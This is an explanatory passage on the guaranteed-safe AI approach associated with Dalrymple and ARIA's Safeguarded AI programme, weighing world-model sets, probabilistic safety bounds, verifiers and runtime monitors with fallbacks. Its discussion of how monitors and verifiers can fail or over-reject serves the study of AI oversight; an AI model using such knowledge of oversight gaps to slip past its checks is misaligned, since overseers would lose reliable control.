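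Using a set of models answers the objection that models are never exact, but it doesn't show that a suitable set exists for every problem. The assumption about drag works because the physics is well understood and because firing the thruster early is safe under every law in the set. For a chatbot's effect on a listener, the only set that is obviously wide enough may allow almost any reaction, in which case no useful reply would pass the verifier.

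Dalrymple and colleagues also answer the charge that the world is too complex by saying that the guarantee can reflect doubts about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001, that is 90 percent over 100 steps but only 37 percent over 1,000. The bound ε has to hold in the states the policy visits, so an average error rate from random tests isn't enough.

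They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This argument is less convincing, because a capable agent can succeed without predicting far ahead, by observing what happens and correcting its course, as a driver does on an unfamiliar road. But a proof of safety has to cover everything that could happen along the way. Even if the AI had an accurate model, people might not be able to extract and check it.

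Their most general reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage over a test programme with unwritten assumptions, because engineers can check a stated assumption, or monitor it in operation and switch to a fallback when it fails. Critics see a tension, because a system with a true guarantee would not need a monitor. In practice, the monitor covers the possibility that the set doesn't contain reality, so the overall guarantee also depends on the monitor detecting this in time.

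Dalrymple has pursued one version of the approach, called Safeguarded AI, at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British research funder. The broader approach needs both better proofs and better sets of models. Progress in automated proof can make verification much less work, but it can't show that a set contains reality, because the proof takes the set as given.

The 2026 work on reachset conformance lets engineers fit the sets to nonlinear models and combine the sets for separate parts into one for a whole machine. They have demonstrated this on systems such as a brake, which they can run repeatedly under controlled conditions. Nobody can record a thousand independent releases of a new virus, or a thousand economies reacting to the same AI system. For such cases, the set has to come from physical law or from assumption, and a cautious set may make a verifier reject almost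 everything. For example, a DNA synthesis verifier that assumed any unfamiliar sequence might be dangerous would block every new vaccine along with new pathogens.
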